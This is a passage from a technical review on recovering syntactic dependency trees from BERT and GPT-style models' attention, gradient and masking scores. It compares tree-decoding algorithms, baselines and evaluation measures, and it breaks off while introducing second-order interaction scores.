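Gold trees contain only words, but BERT adds a marker token at each end of its input. The first step is to delete the rows and columns for these markers, as Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019) did in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*. With a causal model, it helps to include a start marker in the input, even though its scores are discarded, because it can absorb the large scores that the first word would otherwise receive as an attention sink.

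The next step is to merge subword scores into word scores. BERT's tokenizer split about 8% of the words in the data used in *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019). Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, add up the attention a word's pieces receive and average the attention they give, so each word's outgoing attention still sums to one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, measure how much masking one word changes BERT's hidden state at another. They mask all the pieces of a word together and average the effects on the other word's pieces.

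There is no single obvious way to combine the gradient norms of a word's pieces. If a word has two pieces with norms of 3 and 4, the sum is 7, the average is 3.5, and treating the two embeddings as one long vector gives $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. The sum favours words with many pieces, which are mostly rare words. For signed gradient times input, adding the pieces' scores is the natural rule because the sum estimates the effect of shrinking the whole word to zero.

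One then has to decide which side of the matrix represents heads. A word's head could be the word that influences it most or the word that it influences most. Wu and colleagues plotted a sentence ending "this will be a little different", in which "different" strongly affected the words before it and is also their head in the gold tree. *Universal Dependencies according to BERT* (2020) scores both directions separately for each relation. Picking the better direction afterwards uses information from the gold trees, so any baseline should get the same advantage.

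In a causal model, neither option works well, because a word can influence only later words. Treating heads as the words that influence puts every head before its dependents, and treating them as the words influenced puts every head after. English has both orders. In the UD tree for "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the head of "keys" comes later ("rusty") and the head of "cabinet" comes earlier ("keys"). The usual solution is to ignore direction and give each pair of words a single score. Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, add the scores for the two directions, and they got very similar results using the larger score or only one direction. Ravishankar and colleagues multiply them, which favours pairs that attend to each other. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have the same sum as 0.5 and 0.5, but their product is 0.09 instead of 0.25.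 Multiplying doesn't work in a causal model, because one of the two scores is always zero and so is their product. Multiplying also turns two negative scores into a positive one.

If influence scores are signed, one must also decide whether a strong negative influence counts as a link. Hoover and colleagues found that their trees scored slightly higher with absolute values, but kept the signs by default because they hypothesized that linked words make each other more likely.

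### The maximum spanning tree

A spanning tree connects all the words without forming a cycle, and the maximum spanning tree is the one whose links have the highest total score. Four words have 16 possible undirected trees and ten words have 100 million, but Prim's algorithm finds the best one without checking them all. It starts from any word and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

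The example below uses invented symmetric scores for the sentence "dogs chase small cats". In the gold tree, "chase" is the root, "dogs" and "cats" depend on it, and "small" depends on "cats".

| Pair | Score | In the gold tree | In the best-scoring tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| small–cats | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| dogs–chase | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| chase–small | 0.5 | no | yes |
| chase–cats | 0.4 | yes | no |
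| dogs–cats | 0.2 | no | no |
| dogs–small | 0.1 | no | no |

Starting from "dogs", Prim's algorithm adds dogs–chase, then chase–small, then small–cats, for a total of 1.9, compared with 1.8 for the gold tree. This best-scoring tree has two of the three gold links, or 67%. Linking each word to its neighbour produces the same tree, so the same accuracy is possible without using the scores.

The requirement to produce a tree partly causes this error. If each word is linked to its strongest partner, "dogs" pairs with "chase" and "small" with "cats", and both links are correct. The tree needs a third link to connect the pairs, and that link is wrong. Htut and colleagues applied both procedures to attention weights, using strongest partners to look for individual relations and spanning trees to look for complete parses.

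### Roots and directed trees

Choosing a root is enough to turn an undirected tree into a directed one, since every link then points away from the root. When the scores depend on the direction of the link, the best directed tree may contain different links from the best undirected one. McDonald, Pereira and colleagues, in *Non-projective Dependency Parsing using Spanning Tree Algorithms*, treat parsing as a search for the best directed tree and find it with the Chu-Liu/Edmonds algorithm.

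The version in *Graph-Based Decoding for Task Oriented Semantic Parsing* (2021) takes the root as an input and deletes all links into it. It then assigns every other word its highest-scoring head. If the result has no cycles, it is the best tree. With "chase" as the root of the example, "chase" is the head of "dogs", but "small" and "cats" are each other's heads. The algorithm merges these two words into one unit and looks for the best link into it. Linking "chase" to "small" scores 0.5 and keeps "small" as the head of "cats", for a total of 1.3. Linking "chase" to "cats" would give 1.2. In the final tree, "chase" is the head of "dogs" and "small", and "small" is the head of "cats". In longer sentences, the merged unit may belong to another cycle, and the algorithm repeats the step.

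Breaking a cycle means comparing scores from different rows, so the scale of each row matters. Once the root is fixed, adding a constant to the scores of all of one word's candidate heads changes every tree's total equally, because each tree uses exactly one of those scores. But multiplying them by a constant can change which tree scores highest. Taking logarithms of positive scores turns the multiplication into addition, so normalising the rows no longer changes the directed tree.

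The influence matrix doesn't identify the root. Wu et al. and Htut et al. both took it from the gold tree, and both acknowledged that this may inflate their results slightly. *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022), which uses attention weights, instead adds an artificial root node linked to every word with a weight of zero. The algorithm then chooses the root that gives the remaining links the highest total weight. This fails with symmetric scores, because every choice of root gives the same total. *Who is the root in a syntactic dependency structure?* (2025) compares ways to find the root from the links alone, using measures of how central each word is, such as closeness and betweenness.

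An artificial root can also end up with several dependents, which most annotation standards forbid. *Please Mind the Root* (2020) found this in 1.8% of the trees that a trained parser produced for 63 treebanks (collections of parsed sentences), and in 24% of those for Kurmanji, which had only 20 training sentences. If root links have zero weight, this can happen when influence scores can be negative, but not when they are all positive, because giving one of those dependents a real word as its head would then raise the total score.

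### Trees without crossing links

The links of an English sentence, drawn as arcs above the words, rarely cross. Linguists call a tree without crossings projective. McDonald and colleagues note that the gold trees derived from the Penn Treebank, the main English treebank, are projective by convention. In their Czech data, 23% of sentences had a crossing, but crossings involved fewer than 2% of links.

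Eisner's algorithm, from *Three New Probabilistic Models for Dependency Parsing*, finds the best projective tree by working up from short stretches of text to longer ones. For each stretch, it stores the best partial tree headed by the leftmost word and the best one headed by the rightmost word. To link two words, it joins a partial tree that starts at the left word to an adjacent one that ends at the right word. Every word in between already belongs to one of these trees, so no later link can cross the new one. The running time grows with the cube of sentence length, compared with the square for an efficient version of Chu-Liu/Edmonds.

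Forbidding crossing links can raise accuracy substantially. Using the same masking scores for 1,000 English sentences, Wu and colleagues found the correct head 8.5 percentage points more often with Eisner's algorithm, which forbids crossings, than with Chu-Liu/Edmonds, which allows them. Some of that gain comes from the constraint itself, because it favours short links. When Hoover and colleagues filled their matrices with random numbers, the trees recovered 9% of gold links without the constraint and 22% with it.

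### Comparison baselines

These algorithms return a tree for any matrix, even a random one. A tree contains $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ possible links, so with random scores and links allowed to cross, each gold link has a $2/n$ chance of appearing. That is 10% for a sentence of 20 words and 50% for "dogs chase small cats". The percentage of gold links recovered therefore means little without a simpler procedure's score on the same sentences.

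The most important baseline is the neighbour chain, which links each word to the next. It recovered 49% of the gold links in Hoover and colleagues' *Wall Street Journal* sentences, while their random trees with the same link lengths as the gold tree recovered 37%. In Ravishankar and colleagues' tests on 18 languages, the neighbour chain recovered between 36% of gold links (English and German) and 55% (Korean). They suggest that languages with rich word endings have fewer function words between the content words that UD links.

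Even this baseline varies between papers. For the English part of a parallel treebank of 1,000 translated sentences, Ravishankar and colleagues report 36%, Wu and colleagues 40%, and Hoover and colleagues 42%. Different treebank releases or different treatment of punctuation might explain the discrepancy. A five-point lead over a baseline from another paper is therefore weak evidence that a method beats the baseline.

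When scores count direction, the chain must use either the next word or the previous word as each word's head. Wu and colleagues found that choosing the next word was correct for 35.0% of words in that treebank, compared with 10.7% for the previous word.

For single relations, a stricter baseline uses the most common offset between head and dependent, such as "the head is one word to the right". Htut and colleagues found that this rule recovered 79% of adjectival modifiers but 41% of objects, so a method that recovered 60% of each would beat the rule on objects but do worse on adjectival modifiers. The rule has an advantage because it uses the gold label to pick the offset. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) calls an attention head syntactic only if it beats this baseline by at least 10%.

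Running the extraction procedure on an untrained model, with the same architecture but random weights, shows what the architecture and procedure produce without training. This baseline is easy to beat, as trees from Wu and colleagues' untrained BERT had only 10.2% of heads correct, far below the better neighbour chain. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used a more demanding control, a model pretrained on sentences with their words shuffled, which can learn which words occur together but not their normal order.

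### What the measures hide

*Left-corner Methods for Syntactic Modeling with Universal Structural Constraints* defines the unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, as

$$\mathrm{UAS}=\frac{\text{words whose head matches the gold head}}{\text{words}}.$$

The undirected version, UUAS, is the share of gold links recovered, ignoring direction. Both trees have $n-1$ links, so precision (the share of extracted links that are correct) and recall (the share of gold links found) are equal. The directed tree for "dogs chase small cats" has a UUAS of 67% but a UAS of 50%, because "small" and "cats" both have the wrong head.

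UAS counts every departure from the gold tree as an error, even where linguists disagree about the head. UUAS accepts reversed links, so it doesn't show whether a method can tell heads from dependents. Neutral edge direction (NED) is more lenient still, and counts a predicted head as correct if it is the word's gold head, one of its gold dependents, or the head of its gold head. For one set of trees, Wu and colleagues report 41.7% by UAS, 52.1% by UUAS and 69.6% by NED. These scores are 6.7, 12.2 and 28.4 points above the neighbour chain, so how impressive the result looks could depend on the measure.

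These totals don't show which links the method recovers. In Hoover and colleagues' experiments with a masking score, BERT large had a UUAS of 47% and XLNet base, which learned to predict words in random orders, had 45%. But BERT large recovered 81% of links between neighbours and 13% of longer ones, while XLNet recovered 66% and 25%. The neighbour chain recovers 100% and 0%. A separate score for links between non-adjacent words is therefore more informative about syntax than the total.

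The score also depends on how it is averaged. Suppose a method recovers all 3 links of a short sentence and 12 of the 30 links of a long one. Pooling the links gives 45%, while averaging the two sentences' scores gives 70%.

Precision by relation is the share of gold links with a given label, such as subject or object, that the method recovers. This is actually recall, since the extracted links have no labels. It therefore doesn't count false links: a method could recover most objects and also link verbs to many words that aren't their objects. It also doesn't separate the effect of distance from that of the relation, because some relations mostly join neighbouring words. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the accuracy of trees from trained probes fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then levelled off in all five models they tested.

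Average relative rank doesn't require a tree. For each word, one ranks all the other words by score and records the position of the gold head, here scaled so that first place is 0 and last place is 1. Random scores average 0.5. In the example, the gold head ranks first for "dogs" and "small" and second of three for "cats", which gives an average of 0.17. This measure gives credit for near misses, but it doesn't show whether the gold head ever ranks first. In a 20-word sentence, a method that always ranked the gold head second would score 0.06, which is nearly perfect, but its top-ranked word would never be the head. Ranking words by distance alone would also score well, so this measure needs a neighbour baseline like the others.

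*Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020) describes dependency alignment, another measure that doesn't require a tree. It is the share of the total score that falls on gold links. In the example, this is 1.8 out of 2.6, or 69%, while equal scores for all pairs would give 50%. A few very large scores can dominate the measure.

### The effect of the root, sentence length and annotation scheme

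If UAS counts the root, supplying the gold root guarantees one correct answer per sentence, which is 10% of the score for a ten-word sentence and 5% for a twenty-word one. The root also determines which way the links point. If a method recovered all three gold links of "dogs chase small cats" but chose "cats" as the root, the link between "chase" and "cats" would point the wrong way. Both words would then have the wrong head, and UAS would fall to 50% while UUAS stayed at 100%. Comparing a method with a baseline is unfair if only the method receives the root, as when Htut and colleagues compared theirs with a chain that did not use it. Wu and colleagues gave the root to their baselines as well.

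Short sentences raise nearly every score because they have fewer possible wrong links. When Hoover and colleagues switched from full-length newspaper sentences to sentences of at most ten words, scores rose from 9% to 29% for unrestricted random trees, from 37% to 51% for length-matched random trees, and from 49% to 53% for the neighbour chain. *A Survey of Unsupervised Dependency Parsing* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) lists parsers trained without gold trees. Every parser with results for both short sentences and sentences of all lengths scored 7 to 20 points lower on the latter.

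The annotation scheme affects the baselines' scores as well as the method's. For "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", the neighbour chain matches three of the six UD links but four of the six SUD links, because SUD attaches "to" directly to "keys". The method may therefore score higher against SUD trees partly because they contain more links between neighbours, so it needs a separate comparison with the neighbour chain under each scheme.

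Lenient measures such as UUAS and NED cannot fully correct for differences between annotation schemes. In "It closed on Sunday", Wu and colleagues' method made "on" the head of "Sunday", as SUD would, while the gold tree made "Sunday" the head of "on". The predicted tree gets a UAS of 50%, a UUAS of 67% and an NED of 100%. The tree that made "small" the head of "cats" gets the same three scores, although it is wrong under any standard analysis. Telling a different convention from a mistake requires looking at the relations involved or testing against a second scheme.

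### Graphs without a tree

The influences in a model need not form a tree, since a prediction may depend on several words or hardly on any. An alternative is to keep every link above a threshold. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, do this for text that causal models generate. They set negative scores to zero, scale the scores for each generated token to sum to one, and optionally remove weak links. All links run from earlier tokens to later ones, so the graph has no cycles, but a token can have any number of incoming links. They use the graph to trace reasoning across a long answer, not to recover syntax.

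For syntax, the threshold decides how many links the graph has, so precision and recall are no longer necessarily equal. In the example, a threshold of 0.55 keeps two links, both correct, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 67%. A threshold of 0.35 keeps four links, including all three gold ones, for a precision of 75% and a recall of 100%. Using the gold trees to choose the threshold in effect trains one parameter on them, so researchers should choose it on sentences outside the test set.

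## What first-order gradient scores recover

A tree built from gradient scores can be wrong because of the scores or because of the steps that turned them into a tree. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by testing one dependency at a time. They choose sentences in which grammar determines which earlier word matters for a prediction, and check whether that word gets the highest score. They usually test subject–verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are rusty", "keys" should get the highest score when the model predicts "are".

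### "Are" instead of "is"

The logit of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" reflects more than number. It is high partly because a verb fits there and partly because "be" is a common verb. As Yin and Neubig argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022), ordinary attribution scores lump the evidence for all of this together. Their contrastive attribution explains why a model predicts one word, the target, instead of another word, the foil. It differentiates the difference between the two logits:

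$$g_i^{*} = \nabla_{x_i}\,(z_{\text{are}} - z_{\text{is}}).$$

Some invented gradient-times-input scores show the effect:

| | The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for "are" | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Score for "is" | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Contrastive score | 0 | 1.6 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.7 |

When gradient scores are computed for the logit of "are" alone, "cabinet" ranks first because a verb is likely to follow it. But "cabinet" raises the logit of "is" even more. Subtracting the logit of "is" from the logit of "are" cancels whatever supports both forms equally, so "keys" ranks first and the attractor "cabinet" gets a negative score.

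With the gradient norm, one has to subtract the two gradient vectors before measuring the length. If the gradients for "are" and "is" are $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, the difference between their lengths is zero, but the difference between the vectors is $(3, -3)$, which has length $3\sqrt{2} \approx 4.2$. This contrastive norm still has no sign, so an attractor can score as high as the subject.

With a contrastive target, logits and log-probabilities give the same scores, because the term by which they differ cancels. The scores therefore don't shrink to zero just because the model assigns "are" a probability close to 1.

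The drawback of contrastive attribution is that every prediction needs a foil. For agreement the foil is obvious, but for "rusty" it could be "clean", "metal" or "the", and each would give different scores. The method can test a chosen dependency, but it doesn't define a full influence matrix.

### Subjects and attractors

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, ran an early version of this test on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. Hao attributed the same difference between the logits of two verb forms, but used layer-wise relevance propagation instead of gradients. For each of ten sentence templates, Hao counted how often the subject had the highest absolute score among the words before the verb.

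In sentences like "The senators laugh", the subject ranked first 65% of the time. Only two words precede the verb, so a random pick would be right 50% of the time. When a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb, as in the cabinet sentence, the subject ranked first in 32% of cases and the other noun in 28%. In sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh", where six words precede the verb, the subject ranked first in 16% of cases. Without "that", which leaves five words, it did so in 20%. Both figures are about what random picking would give, yet the network chose the right verb form in 69% of cases with "that" and 57% without it.

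Hao still concludes that the network matches verbs with their subjects, mainly because it was more accurate on the templates where the subject ranked first more often (a correlation of 0.65). This is suggestive, but it rests on only ten templates. A low score for the subject is also ambiguous, because either the network ignores the subject or the attribution method misses its effect, and the test can't check both at once. Hao notes that earlier researchers had used the same test to grade attribution methods, assuming that the network behaved sensibly.

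The determiner "the" often scored as high as the nouns, although it has the same form in the singular and the plural. Hao suspects that the capital letter in "The" helps the network recognise the first noun as a likely subject. Without capitals, accuracy across a prepositional phrase dropped from 84% to 65%. If Hao is right, a high score for "The" correctly reflects what the network uses but would still add a wrong link to the tree.

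Lu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, ran the test on a transformer. They masked the verb in sentences such as "the farmer that the assistants love is old" and applied integrated gradients to a six-layer BERT, again with the difference between two verb forms as the target. In their examples, the subject pushed the model towards the correct form and the attractor pushed it towards the wrong one. Lu and colleagues use these examples to explore the method, not to evaluate it, so the examples don't show how often the pattern holds.

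They also traced the route of the influence with an algorithm that starts from a word's embedding and picks the position with the most influence in each layer. The subject's influence mostly stayed at the subject's position, passing between layers through the skip connections that copy a hidden state forward. An attention head carried it to the masked verb only in the last layer. This suggests that agreement, at least in this small model, involves one direct transfer between the two words that the dependency links.

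Other words influenced the verb in ways that have no counterpart in the parse tree. When the subject was singular, the influence of "that" followed the same route as the subject's, as if "that" were a singular pronoun instead of the start of a relative clause. The clause's own verb, which depends on "farmer" in the parse tree, also had an effect. "Love" and "hate" pushed the model towards the correct singular form more strongly than "like" did, and accuracy was 100% with "love", 99% with "hate" and 82% with "like".

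The greedy search can miss the highest-valued path, because the best first step may not lead to the best complete path. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2023) gives an exact solution. A gradient is the sum over all paths from a word to the output, where each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. If three paths contribute 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6, the gradient is 0.3, while the highest-valued path contributes 0.5. Replacing addition with the maximum in the backward pass finds that path in about the same number of steps as computing an ordinary gradient.

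Du and colleagues applied this to 670 sentences with attractors from Linzen and colleagues' dataset, using a BERT model of the same size. On average, the strongest path had a higher value for the subject than for the attractors. This is better evidence than a few examples, but they report averages rather than the share of sentences in which the subject had the highest value. The paths again ran mostly through skip connections until the last layer.

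In that layer, 76% of the subject's strongest-path gradient ran through its keys. A token's key is the vector that determines how much other positions attend to it, so this path affects the output by changing the attention weights. The frozen variant of the gradient holds those weights fixed, which removes the path. The 76% covers only the strongest path, so it doesn't measure how much of the whole gradient would be lost, but it suggests that freezing attention may discard much of the evidence for this dependency.

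### Nearby and distant evidence

Yin and Neubig tested more constructions, using BLiMP, a benchmark of English sentence pairs that are nearly identical except that only one is grammatical. For most constructions, they used an automatic parser to find the earlier word that determines which version is grammatical, such as the subject or the determiner. Their main measure is mean reciprocal rank. A sentence scores 1 if that word has the highest attribution score, 0.5 if it comes second, 0.33 if third, and so on. The table shows some results for GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

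| Deciding word | Average distance | Random scores | Gradient times input | Contrastive gradient times input | Gradient norm | Contrastive gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner next to its noun ("this mouse") | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Determiner before an adjective ("those lucky guys") | 2.1 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Antecedent of "themselves" or "herself" | 2.9 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
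| Subject before an intervening noun ("A sketch of lights doesn't") | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Plain gradient times input scores an almost perfect 0.98 when a determiner is next to its noun, but only 0.35, worse than random, when a single adjective separates them. Yin and Neubig explain that the method usually ranks the word just before the prediction highest. A tree built from these scores would presumably look much like the neighbour chain, regardless of what the model has learned about grammar.

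The contrast removes much of this bias. It raises the score for the subject from 0.37 to 0.63, and Yin and Neubig found that in most comparisons it helped more when the deciding word was further away. It lowers the score for adjacent determiners because the preceding word is no longer favoured automatically. The bias also depends on the model. In GPT-Neo, a similar causal model with 2.7 billion parameters, plain gradient times input scored only 0.38 even on adjacent determiners.

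Clustering foils by their contrastive scores can also group them by grammar. Yin and Neubig took frequent words as targets, computed scores against 10,000 foils in 500 Wikipedia sentences per target, and clustered foils with similar scores. When the target was the singular noun "page", plural nouns formed a cluster, even though their nearest neighbours in embedding space were mostly words with related meanings. The evidence against a plural noun is thus similar whichever noun it is, as one would expect if the model uses the determiner to choose between singular and plural. But a high contrastive score can also reflect word association rather than syntax. To distinguish "black" from other colours, the model relied on words such as "relativity", presumably because of black holes.

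Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, repeated these tests and added the agreement sentences of Linzen and colleagues, where the subject is much further from the verb. They left out two sets of BLiMP sentences, because in "Many people have" both "many" and "people" show that the subject is plural, so there is no single right answer. All their scores are contrastive. These are the results for GPT-2 small:

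| Sentences | Average distance | Random scores | Gradient times input | Gradient norm | Erasure | ALTI-Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, noun between subject and verb | 3.9 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| Linzen and colleagues, shortest distances | 8.0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Linzen and colleagues, longest distances | 16.4 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| BLiMP, determiner before an adjective | 2.1 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

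The gradient norm finds subjects clearly more often than random scores do, even at a distance of 16 words. Gradient times input does worse than random here, despite the contrast. On determiners, both scores are below random, and the gradient norm tends to rank the determiner near the bottom. Erasure, which removes a word and measures the change in the output, does much better on determiners, so the model responds to the determiner even though its gradient is small.

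ALTI-Logit, the researchers' own method, gives the best results in every row. In each layer, it calculates how much the attention output from each position adds to the logit difference. It then divides each contribution among the original words according to how much of each word that position contains. For example, if one position adds 10 and half of it comes from "upon", and another adds 4 and a quarter of it comes from "upon", then "upon" gets $5 + 1 = 6$. The method treats attention weights as fixed and uses no gradients.

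This is hard to reconcile with the finding of Du and colleagues that the strongest path runs through the attention weights. One model is masked and the other causal, and the methods measure different things. A gradient measures the effect a small change to "keys" would have, while ALTI-Logit measures how much of the actual logit came from "keys". ALTI-Logit seems more useful for finding the word that grammar selects, but that doesn't mean it describes the model's computation more accurately, because the test measures agreement with a linguistic rule.

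The exact numbers should also be treated with caution. On sentences with a noun between subject and verb, Yin and Neubig report 0.63 for contrastive gradient times input in the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2, well above random. Ferrando and colleagues report 0.48 for the same score, model and construction, slightly below random. Differences in implementation or sentence selection might explain the gap of 0.15, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

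### Dependencies of every type

Agreement is one relation among dozens, and few of the others come with a natural foil. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, used a score that needs none and tested it on all relations. Their model was OPT-125M, a causal model with about 125 million parameters. Under the frozen variant, its logits $z$ for the next word divide exactly into a vector $z^{(k)}$ for each earlier token $k$ and a remainder $b$ from the model's bias terms:

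$$z = \sum_k z^{(k)} + b.$$

To score token $k$, Oh and Schuler subtract its vector from the logits and measure how far the log-probability of the actual next word $w$ falls:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LP}_k = \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}(z)_w - \log_2 \mathrm{softmax}\big(z - z^{(k)}\big)_w.$$

Suppose the vocabulary contains only "are" and "is", with logits of 3 and 1. The probability of "are" is then 0.88. If "keys" contributes 1.5 to the first logit and −0.5 to the second, subtracting its contribution leaves both logits at 1.5, and the probability falls to 0.5. The score of "keys" is 0.82 bits.

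Subtracting the contribution of "keys" differs from deleting the word from the sentence, because the attention weights and the contributions of other words still reflect its presence. But a single forward pass gives scores for all earlier words. The measure also doesn't require a choice of rule for merging subwords, since one subtracts all the pieces of an earlier word together and adds up the log-probability changes for the pieces of the predicted word.

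Oh and Schuler compared the scores with gold links in 1,700 *Wall Street Journal* sentences. Because the model is causal, they ignored direction and assessed each link at its later word. If a word had $n$ links to earlier words, they selected the $n$ highest-scoring earlier words in the sentence. The table shows the percentage of correct selections. It also shows pointwise mutual information (PMI), the base-2 logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Oh and Schuler computed PMI separately for adjacent words and for words in the same document.

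| Relation | Highest ΔLP | Random choice | PMI, adjacent words | PMI, same document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectival modifier | 82.6 | 36.0 | 4.36 | 2.17 |
| Compound | 80.4 | 39.6 | 4.97 | 2.93 |
| Direct object | 70.4 | 22.0 | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Subject | 61.2 | 39.8 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
| Nominal modifier | 53.8 | 26.1 | −0.41 | 1.84 |
| Oblique | 52.5 | 24.3 | −0.68 | 1.54 |
| Case marker | 52.4 | 28.0 | −0.29 | 1.08 |
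| Determiner | 52.0 | 36.5 | 1.51 | 1.08 |
| All relations | 56.2 | 29.2 | 1.11 | 1.58 |

The overall figure, 56.2%, is nearly twice the rate for random choice. It is comparable to UUAS, except that the gold parse supplied the number of links for each word and the selected links don't have to form a tree. Both differences probably make the task easier.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. A rule that selected the $n$ nearest earlier words would recover every gold link between neighbours, and linking each word to the next recovered 49% of gold links in the *Wall Street Journal* sentences of Hoover and colleagues. If the proportion is similar here, the advantage of gradient scores over that rule is at most about seven points, compared with 27 over random choice.

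The same problem affects the best individual results. The fixed-offset rule of Htut and colleagues was correct for 79% of adjectival modifiers, so the gradient scores' 82.6% is unimpressive. For objects, the rule was correct only 41% of the time, compared with 70.4% for the gradient scores. These comparisons are rough because the corpora and procedures differ, but the objects seem to be the best evidence in the table that the scores follow something other than distance.

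Oh and Schuler explain the differences between relations mainly by word association. Adjectival modifiers and compounds have the highest precision and the highest PMI. Oh and Schuler point out that direct objects don't fit, since their precision is high but their PMI is low. Determiners don't fit well either, since their adjacent-word PMI is higher than that of direct objects but their precision is 18 points lower. A plausible reason is that "the" can precede almost any noun, so it does little to predict the next one.

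### What predicts a high score

To separate association from syntax, Oh and Schuler fitted a regression to 162,882 predicted words from a second corpus, which includes news, telephone conversations and weblogs. For each predicted word, they took the earlier word with the highest ΔLP and tried to predict that score. The regression started with the predicted word's position, its log-probability and the distance between the two words. They then added four more predictors one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the fit.

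| Predictor, in order of inclusion | Gain in log-likelihood | Standardised coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| PMI, adjacent words | 6,151 | 1.22 |
| PMI, same document | 3,195 | 1.29 |
| Syntactic dependency | 1,982 | 1.06 |
| Coreference (both words refer to the same thing) | 26 | 0.12 |

Oh and Schuler conclude that language models rely primarily on word association, followed by dependencies and coreference. The gains in the table support this order but exaggerate the differences. Each gain measures only what a predictor adds to those above it, so any improvement that adjacent-word PMI and dependency could both explain counts toward PMI's gain. In the final model, which includes all predictors, dependency's coefficient is close to those of the two association measures. This suggests that dependency makes a substantial contribution that the two association measures can't explain.

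The regression also includes only the top-scoring word for each prediction, so it shows what predicts the size of the top score, not why that word scored highest. Suppose the top-scoring word were always a syntactic head or dependent, but the size of its score depended only on association. Dependency would then be constant across the data and explain none of the variation in scores, even though the scores would identify a gold link every time. The precision table addresses more directly which words score highest.

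These results don't automatically apply to gradients. Oh and Schuler compared ΔLP with gradient norms and the norms of gradient times input over more than 180 million word pairs and found weak correlations, though stronger than those with attention weights. One reason they give is that a confident prediction shrinks all of its gradient scores. Because the correlations pool all rows, they could be low even if the two scores ranked the words within each row similarly. The weak correlations therefore show that the measures aren't interchangeable, but not that they would produce different trees.

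The nearest follow-up that uses actual gradients is *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025), which compares the words that matter for predicting the next word with those that matter for predicting brain activity. For next-word prediction, the highest scores showed "a clear bias toward syntactic features", while for brain activity more of the attribution fell on meaning and discourse. This is consistent with dependency affecting the scores, but the study measures proportions of attribution, not whether the scores recover particular links.

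### The missing test

No published study seems to have decoded whole dependency trees from a pretrained transformer's first-order gradients and reported UAS or UUAS. Searches that concentrated on 2025 and 2026 found none. Wu and colleagues ran this test with masking, and others, most recently Vigneaux and colleagues, ran it with trained probes. Liu and colleagues computed gradient scores for six recent language models but evaluated the scores by removing tokens. *Using Integrated Gradients and Constituency Parse Trees to explain Linguistic Acceptability* (Nayak and Timmapathini, 2021) combines gradients with trees, but it takes the trees from a parser and adds up the scores within each phrase.

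A study of Jacobians by Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, suggests one difficulty for such a test. They added up each token's influence on all later positions, which corresponds to a column total of the influence matrix, and estimated this influence from gradients in 16 models from six families. After they removed the effect of position, each model's totals had an average correlation of 0.77 with the consensus of the other models. A version that needs less compute, based on attention weights, gave similar agreement across 67 models. They report that this shared profile doesn't align strongly with classical syntactic structure.

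A column total doesn't show which words a token influences, so this result leaves open whether the individual scores contain a tree. But it does mean that, across models, some tokens influence nearly everything after them for reasons that have little to do with syntax. A spanning tree would tend to attach too many words to these tokens. Dividing each column by its total before building the tree might help, and this would be easy to test.

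Computing gradient scores for a thousand 20-word sentences would take 20,000 backward passes, or about nine minutes at the speed Liu and colleagues measured on a single prompt. A masked model would be better for a first test because it gives scores in both directions and lets researchers reuse the sentences and tree-building steps of Wu and colleagues. The most useful result would be the share of dependencies between non-adjacent words that gradient scores recover, compared with the share that masking recovers from the same model.

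## Second-order scores for interactions between tokens

Each entry of an influence matrix measures how one token affects the model's output at another. Two tokens can also affect a single output jointly, so that the effect of one depends on the other. Agreement works this way, since a plural subject makes a sentence better if the verb is plural and worse if the verb is singular. Interaction scores measure these joint effects, and a few researchers have tested whether the scores are larger between words linked by a syntactic dependency.

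### Influence and interaction

Suppose a model rates the acceptability of a sentence as

$$f = s\,v + a,$$

where $s$ and $v$ give the grammatical number of the subject and the verb (+1 for plural, −1 for singular) and $a$ is the effect of an adverb. The product is 1 if the subject and verb agree and −1 if they don't.

If the subject and verb are both plural, the derivatives of $f$ with respect to $s$, $v$ and $a$ are all 1. These first-order scores show that all three words matter, but not that the subject and verb belong together. The mixed second derivative shows this by measuring how fast the derivative for one input changes as another input changes. It is 1 for the subject and verb, and 0 for the adverb paired with either of them, because the adverb adds the same amount whatever the other words are.

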